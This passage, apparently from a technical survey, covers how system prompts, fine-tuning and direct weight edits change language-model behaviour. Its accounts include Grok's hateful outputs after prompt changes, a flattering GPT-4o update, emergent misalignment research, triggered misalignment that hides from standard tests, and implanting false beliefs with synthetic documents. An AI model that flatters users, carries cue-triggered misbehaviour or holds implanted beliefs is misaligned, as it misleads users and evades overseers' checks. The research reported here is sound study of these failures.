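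The chance of keeping every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. These results understate how well models follow ordinary prompts, because many of Vasileva's constraints are word puzzles, such as avoiding a common letter or writing a sentence that correctly gives its own length. On average, the models passed even a single constraint only 70.7% of the time. Having the model plan its answer first didn't help. Letting it correct its own answer, or giving it up to five tries, allowed it to handle only one or two more constraints.

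Mu and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier models. They took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game and added up to 20 if-then rules, each requiring particular text in a particular situation. The tests involved no conflicts, long conversations or hostile users, but the success rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two other models all approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real prompts the researchers had collected contained 5.1 guardrails on average.

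*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary use, in which the model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules set features such as the length, the first word and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
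| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Each added rule seems to make the model slightly less likely to follow the others. At ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5's score corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in about 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%, which corresponds to about 96.5% per rule. Eliav also found that changing the layout, for example from bullet points to plain text, gave no consistent advantage. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

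*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys earlier work, including AgentIF, a test that used the long instructions of working agent products. Even the best model followed fewer than 30% of them completely. For a business, the cheapest improvement may be to delete rules that no longer serve a purpose. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* suggests having a model rewrite all the rules once, then reusing the result. This helped smaller models but was unnecessary for the strongest ones.

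The order of the rules matters too, though nobody has found an order that suits every model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude and Gemini models complied more with constraints near the end of a prompt, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to comply more with those near the start. Vasileva shuffled lists of up to 12 constraints and found that position had almost no effect. Kutomanov cites a study of far longer lists in which late instructions failed noticeably more often than early ones, with the widest gap at 150 to 200 instructions. Order therefore probably matters little in a short prompt, but in a long one it's worth moving an important rule to see whether the model follows it more often.

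### Long conversations

A model may stop following a rule as a conversation goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, using rules that real users had given to chatbots. With one rule, given at the start, average accuracy dropped by 26% between the first turn and the last. It dropped by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% with rules added during the conversation. Gemini did best, but its accuracy fell by 25% with three rules given at the start and by 40% when the rules were added one by one.

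These rules came from the user, so models might follow rules in a system prompt more reliably. Another reason for caution is that the software dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew a model's context, and for some models that text may have included the rule itself. Products that trim long conversations should check that they always keep the system prompt.

Researchers don't fully understand the decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the system prompt loses influence because the model's attention spreads over more text as the conversation grows. Consistent with this, Mu and colleagues found that putting examples of unrelated tasks before the final question made the model follow its instructions less when the examples were separate turns than when they were in one long message.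 With separate turns, adding more examples also made the problem worse.

Repeating the rules helps models follow them. In one study that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns as requirements accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by 22.3 percentage points. In another, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy similarly returned to its starting level, but then often declined faster than before. A product built for long sessions may therefore need to repeat its important rules every few turns rather than just once.

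### The goblin rule

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which one system prompt helped create and another suppressed. The first prompt defined the Nerdy personality. It called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI has published don't mention any creatures. Those came from training, where the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

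OpenAI found the habit partly by luck. After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and use of "goblin" had risen by more, but the increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't investigate the cause until GPT-5.4.

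By then the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting, probably partly because the model's own creature-filled answers were reused as training examples. The investigators also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, and the Codex rule lists all four.

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March was also a change of prompt. This setting had produced the most mentions of goblins, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often once it was gone. But withdrawing the prompt couldn't remove what the model had already learned. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting.

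That left the ban in the Codex prompt as a stopgap until OpenAI could release a model trained without the faulty reward. The company hasn't published how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the ban, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. Research on similar rules is mixed. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which giving the model a demanding task at the same time hardly affected its compliance with prohibitions, but reduced its compliance with requirements about the end of an answer by up to 50%. Mu and colleagues, however, found that adding a list of banned words made their tests much harder for small Llama models. Unlike a plain word ban, the Codex rule also requires the model to judge whether a query clearly calls for a creature, because it makes an exception for those queries.

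### A few lines in Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At least three times in 2025, the company blamed Grok's behaviour on a change to its instructions. The cases from May and July show how far the effects of a few lines can spread.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one person had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. An instruction about one topic had therefore affected answers about television and baseball, the kind of damage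 that locality tests are used to detect after a weight edit. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

The next day, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that this might have been a side effect of the same change, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". xAI had not said whether the two were connected, and the reported wording came from Grok's own description of its prompt, which may not be accurate.

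The July case was worse, with Grok posting antisemitic abuse, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that a code update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers removed lines and compared the results until they found three that were responsible. One described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

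The line about tone led Grok to match hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing, according to xAI, and in some cases the instruction to be engaging overrode Grok's core values. The line about tone would look harmless in most reviews, and a test on polite posts would probably have missed both effects.

Before xAI published this explanation, outsiders blamed another line. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a weekend update that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July but didn't list it among the causes. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that the prompt for the next model, Grok 4, contained a similar permission. So the line may not have been enough to cause the outburst by itself,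 although Grok 4 is a different model and could react differently to the same words.

Musk put part of the blame on the model. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered internet text, and that the new instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. These accounts are compatible with xAI's explanation. Three lines of instructions don't contain a set of antisemitic stereotypes, so the model must have got them from its training or from the posts it was answering.

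The New York Times later ran a test that was closer to an experiment, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it had the May prompt, but answered when it had the 6 July prompt. Rerunning old prompts separates the effect of the prompt from the effects of anything else the company changed, and anyone who keeps old versions can do it.

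### What prompts do well

xAI's next repairs show why developers reach for prompts first. Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions. By 15 July, xAI had added instructions against both, and Willison (2025) could read and quote the new lines because the company had posted them publicly. xAI later added three more words, "even when asked", to one of them, presumably after finding a case that the first version missed.

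A system prompt is easier to inspect and undo than any change to the weights. Deleting a sentence restores the earlier behaviour exactly, as long as nothing else has changed. OpenAI's command for bringing back the goblins copies the Codex instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts the program with what remains. A business that rents a model without access to its weights can edit its own prompt in the same way. A prompt can also state an exception in plain words, which is hard to do with a steering vector. However, the model has to process the added text on every request, and it won't necessarily reason from a false statement placed in the prompt.

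Published findings conflict on the extent of these advantages. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and sorted their claims about system prompts into those for and against each use. The papers differed on whether longer, more specific prompts or shorter ones work best. Some found that giving the model a role improved its answers, while others found little effect or an essentially random one. The review contains no new measurements, and many of the papers tested models that are now old, but it shows that advice from one model or task may not transfer to another.

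It mainly warns of what Neumann and colleagues call a "false sense of control". People can read a system prompt, so they tend to assume that the model follows it. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell models to the government cite their system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give evaluators the prompt, but not to log later changes. Grok shows the problem with relying on the text alone. According to The Decoder, by April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed.

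## Changing behaviour and facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behaviour no longer depends on a sentence in the prompt. A fine-tuned model can name Norvik's new chief executive, or leave goblins out of its answers, without instructions in the context to do so. But people can't read the change as they can read a prompt, and the training examples only partly determine what the model learns.

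### How the training works

A developer collects examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give, such as "Who runs Norvik Tools?" with "Daniel Osei". The training program measures how improbable the model currently finds those answers. This measure is the loss:

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*_θ(answer | prompt)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the sum runs over the examples. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 99% adds about 0.01. The program then computes the gradient ∇*L*, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

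θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. A step normally uses a batch of examples, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, so an epoch took 43 steps.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual cheaper choice. It keeps an original matrix *W* fixed, trains two thin matrices *A* and *B*, and adds their product:

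*W′* = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If the rank *r* is 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as *W*. The constant α scales their product. An operator can store the add-on in a separate file and remove it later to restore the original model.

A small add-on can still have wide effects because it acts on every text the model processes. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) taught GPT-2 XL 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. Locality, a measure of how well the model's other answers are preserved, was 74.3% with LoRA and 74.4% without it, so training fewer parameters did not protect those answers any better.

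Writing the ideal answer is easy for Norvik but harder for a habit, where people can more readily say which of two answers they prefer. Preference training uses such pairs. In a common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a prompt *x* with a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻ is

−log σ( β log [*p*_θ(*y*⁺|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [*p*_θ(*y*⁻|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

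where *p*₀ is the model before training, σ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. For the goblin habit, the two answers could explain the same database error, one with a goblin and one without.

Reinforcement learning, the source of the goblin habit, needs no example answers because it uses a reward to score the answers the model writes itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT first with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning that uses several rewards at once.

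### Many rules fit the same examples

The loss depends only on the training examples. Suppose every example is a question about who runs Norvik, with the answer "Daniel Osei". A model that has learned of the appointment gets a low loss, but so does a model that outputs "Daniel Osei" whenever the prompt contains the word "Norvik". Adding the nearby questions from the change request to the training examples rules out that mistake but leaves others, because more than one rule fits any finite set of examples.

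The problem is worse for behaviour. A thousand training answers without goblins fit the rule "don't mention goblins", but they also fit "don't use metaphors" and "write drily". Which rule the model learns depends on what it already represents and on which changes to the weights lower the loss most easily. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) cites Soligo et al. (2026), who argue that training can produce a broad rule because the optimiser finds it more easily than the narrow one.

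Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is benign, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known case of fine-tuning that changed a model's behaviour far beyond the training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

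*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers in that experiment were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same kind of insecure code, but in these examples the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Most of the misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly the same, so learning to write flawed code can't by itself explain why the misalignment spread. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, since only the original set showed it slipping flaws into a trusting user's program.

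In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

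Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had some representation of a malicious speaker that training could strengthen.

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each a direction in the activations. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after training on bad advice, then added or subtracted the top 1,000 and identified the ten that most changed the model's behaviour. Adding the most influential one, which they labelled a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

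This supports the best explanation so far, which is that a model trained on human writing learns to represent many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. A malicious or reckless speaker would confidently give wrong advice, so strengthening the representation of that speaker lowers the loss on training examples that contain such advice. The stronger representation also changes the model's answers on other topics.

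Nadaf tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model. Nadaf ran the same text through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. The differences in activations were used to find a small set of directions, which existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the model without training it on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

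But Nadaf also found that removing the directions stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so this method wouldn't help a developer who wants that behaviour without the spread. In this model, training on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and training on the educational version gave 4.5–8.0%, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o was absent, or even reversed.

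Domingues and colleagues describe the explanation as still contested. Some researchers emphasize the intent that the data implies, while others emphasize the mechanics of training. These accounts could be compatible, but it is hard to decide between them from experiments that use different models and datasets.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. Training a model to give harmful answers therefore seems riskier than training it on text about people who do harm.

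Estimates of how common the effect is also vary with the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned in both runs. Smaller models can still become misaligned with other data, as Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model did after training on bad advice.

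A single rate can also hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues built a 3,202-item test that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened.

### Predicting and limiting the spread

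It would take fewer resources to spot a dangerous dataset before training on it than afterwards. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a particular failure, such as deception. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. When asked directly, frontier models did no better than guessing. On a balanced set, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

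Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the problem up. In their method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how coherently and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how prone the original model is to it. The method scored 69.7% on the balanced set. Its AUROC was 0.801, meaning that about 80% of the time it gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. That is accurate enough to help decide which datasets need closer testing, but not to replace the tests. Removing the examples it flagged from a real chat dataset usually improved models' multiple-choice results, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

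Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the original model's activations on the test questions could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. They also tried changing the learning schedule to find a narrower solution, but no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

Stopping earlier helped more in the experiments of Schreiber and Goldstein. They saved a copy of each model every five steps and found that the models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average, and 75% in the worst run. GPT-4o's training service didn't provide intermediate copies, so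 the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. All these runs trained models to write insecure code. Early stopping was less reliable with medical data, where it prevented the spread of misalignment in 67% of cases.

Other remedies can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when they added a system prompt asking for each answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

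Fine-tuning on recipes had similar effects. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Further training on good examples can hide misalignment in the same way. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues. They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the examples no longer imply a malicious assistant. This prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but statements of a similar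 form could trigger it later, even if they meant the opposite.

A quick recovery may also be partly an effect of style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Misalignment fell sharply after 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

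Tests of a fine-tuned model should therefore include questions that resemble the training data in topic and format, as well as ordinary traffic. For instance, if the Norvik examples were all short business profiles, the testers should also ask unrelated questions in that format.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Fine-tuning can introduce an unwanted change that reaches users even when the data contains no bad examples, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

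The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers that the new reward did. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive, and later called this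 the wrong decision.

By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Unlike xAI's engineers, who could delete three lines from Grok's prompt, OpenAI couldn't remove only the part that caused the flattery, because the update had mixed several changes into one set of weights. It had to withdraw the whole update, including the parts that worked.

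### Why fine-tuning looked like a poor way to change facts

Researchers who developed direct edits usually treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for changing facts. It taught the model the new fact but damaged others. For example, after fine-tuning with the FT-L method, GPT-J kept only about 1% of its answers to neighbouring questions.

Gangadhar and Stratos showed that much of this damage came from the choice of training examples. The simplest approach trains the model on the whole sentence that states a new fact. They instead calculated the loss only on the answer and added two kinds of examples for each fact. The first was 15 versions of the prompt with random text in front, which helped the model give the new answer in other contexts. The second was 20 facts that should stay the same. For 10,000 facts, this produced 360,000 examples, and training took about two hours on eight graphics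 processors.

The table shows their results for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Each row from the third to the fifth adds one change.

| Training | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Whole sentences | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Prompts with random text in front | 100% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
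| Facts that should stay the same | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

The unchanged facts nearly doubled locality and brought fine-tuning level with MEMIT. These scores only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers, though. In free text, a measure of how varied the model's writing was fell from 622 to 352, which indicates heavy repetition. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training brought it back up to 609, with little harm to the edits.

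### One fact at a time, or all of them together

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* identifies the order of training as another fault. Editing researchers usually trained a model on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. The paper calls this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, taking a small step on every fact and then going through them all again.

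Depth-first training, which finishes with each fact before moving to the next, lets later facts overwrite earlier ones. After Llama 3 8B was trained this way on 1,000 facts from the ZsRE dataset, in five groups of 200, it gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes over all the facts, it gave the new answer for at least 97% of every group.

The next table compares the two orders on the same model and question set. FT-M fine-tunes the MLP in one layer. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that has a limited number of trainable weights and gives more of them to the more important matrices. General ability is the average score on five tests, including school mathematics, translation and general knowledge. The original model scored 57.3%.

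| Method and order | Reliability | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, each fact to completion | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3% |
| FT-M, passes over all facts | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA, each fact to completion | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.8% |
| AdaLoRA, passes over all facts | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9% |

Changing the order made the edits work, but the model still lost almost a third of its general ability with FT-M. Each training step in these runs used a single fact, whose gradient can move the weights erratically. Averaging gradients over a batch of facts made training more stable, and FT-M then preserved general ability better than AdaLoRA did. Larger batches made the new answers somewhat less robust to rewording, but extra examples can offset this.

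The new order didn't help FT-L, which stayed at 0% reliability because it trains only on the last token of the answer and so never learns to produce the rest. The researchers also added an end-of-answer marker to the training data for all the methods they compared. Earlier implementations had left it out, which helps explain why edited models kept writing after a correct answer.

### Where to train, and how far it scales

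To find the best part of the model to train, the researchers then tried five choices in each of Llama's 32 layers, from the whole layer to a single MLP matrix, and fine-tuned the model separately for each of the 160 combinations. The model learned the new answers in almost every case. This casts doubt on the idea that each fact is stored in a few particular layers, because a successful change in one place doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there.

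The location of the trained weights mattered more for rewordings and general ability. Training early layers gave the best generalisation, while training a single MLP matrix in a later layer did the least harm to other skills. For Llama, the researchers chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22. Later layers also worked well for Qwen2.5-7B, but layer 6 worked best.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF (localised fine-tuning, breadth-first), fine-tunes a chosen part of the model in small batches, with repeated passes over the edits. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, Llama gave the new answer 99.0% of the time when writing freely, and 75.8% of the time when the question was reworded. It scored 57.0% on general ability, almost unchanged from before the edits. AlphaEdit, a direct editing method, scored 64.5%, 40.6% and 54.7% on the same three measures. It also took about 12 seconds per edit, compared with 0.3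 seconds for LocFT-BF.

Training all the weights instead gave better generalisation but could severely reduce the model's general ability. In a comparison using the same software for both methods, full fine-tuning on ZsRE reduced Llama's general ability score to 40.4%, while the localised method left it at 56.0%. Mistral 7B's score fell from 44.8% to 16.1% with full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B showed no loss on ZsRE, so the paper's description of the damage as catastrophic doesn't fit every model.

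LocFT-BF also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 ZsRE edits, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B still gave nearly all the new answers and kept their general ability, though they failed more often on reworded questions. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights learned 99.8% of 100,000 edits but answered only 57.6% of the reworded questions correctly. Its general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

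These results show that fine-tuning can change many facts reliably, contrary to the old view, but they don't show that it changes only those facts. The researchers measured general ability instead of locality, and a model can do just as well at mathematics and translation after it has started wrongly naming Daniel Osei as the head of Halden Pumps. All 100,000 facts were also available from the start. When a new correction arrives, the researchers recommend adding it to the stored set and training again, or waiting until several have accumulated, so a developer has to keep every earlier correction.

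Fine-tuning also often fails on reworded prompts. Qwen2.5-7B trained on only one question and answer per edit, and after 3,000 CounterFact edits it gave the new answer to 11.8% of reworded prompts. Adding five versions of each prompt with random text in front raised this to 44.9%.

### Training on documents from a world where the claim is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes the idea of varied examples much further. It trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all take the new claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Believe It or Not*, where they mostly use it to put false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time:

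1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. For Norvik, it would say when Osei took over, why Berg stepped down and that she now chairs the board.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then suggest specific documents of each type.
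3. Have it write the documents in full, then criticise and revise them.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mask it so that the loss ignores it. The model sees the tag but doesn't learn to write it.
5. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
6. Fine-tune the model on the mixture with LoRA, predicting each next token as in its original training, rather than answering questions.

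The description also specifies details that a single-sentence edit leaves open, such as Berg's present job, which the documents can mention in passing hundreds of times. The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. Slocum and colleagues found that the claim carried over to related questions much better with varied documents than with paraphrases of the description.

The tag and the web texts are there to limit side effects. Without them, the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions, a habit much like the one with the goblins. The tag probably helps because the model can link the unusual run of documents to the tag instead of treating the topic as relevant everywhere. The web texts provide many examples in which the fact doesn't come up.

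Fine-tuning a model to change a single fact, such as who a company's chief executive is, takes a lot of work. Afterwards, the model often uses the new fact much like its other knowledge, unless the claim contradicts something basic about the world.

Whether the model accepts a new fact may also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of them harmful in themselves. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model was on unrelated questions. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mild errors to more than 60% after training on the worst ones.

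They then changed single facts, which is closer to an ordinary update. They chose 12 recent news events whose true outcome the model clearly favoured, and trained it on a false outcome for each, using two datasets. For the first, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a coherent account of a world where that outcome had happened. They removed these instructions before training, so the datasets differed only in their answers. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first, misalignment correlated strongly (0.96) with how far the model's activations still marked the original fact as true.

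A real change of chief executive contradicts what the model learned earlier, so it could carry the same risk. The risk is probably small for a little-known firm, because the model has no strong belief about it to overcome. The risk is harder to dismiss for a famous firm, and checking the data beforehand wouldn't rule it out. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, though each flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

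## Rewriting one fact in the weights

Fine-tuning finds weight changes by gradient descent, whereas ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) calculates them with a formula. The researcher picks one matrix in one layer, and the formula gives a new version that produces the new fact while disturbing the matrix's other outputs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues developed ROME to test a theory about where language models store facts, and they say it isn't meant for changing models on a large scale. Parts of that theory are now in doubt, but the formula works without it, and later methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on the formula.

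### Causal tracing

To find out which parts of a model matter when it recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues spoiled the input and then repaired one piece of the computation at a time. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
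3. Run it with the same noise, but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

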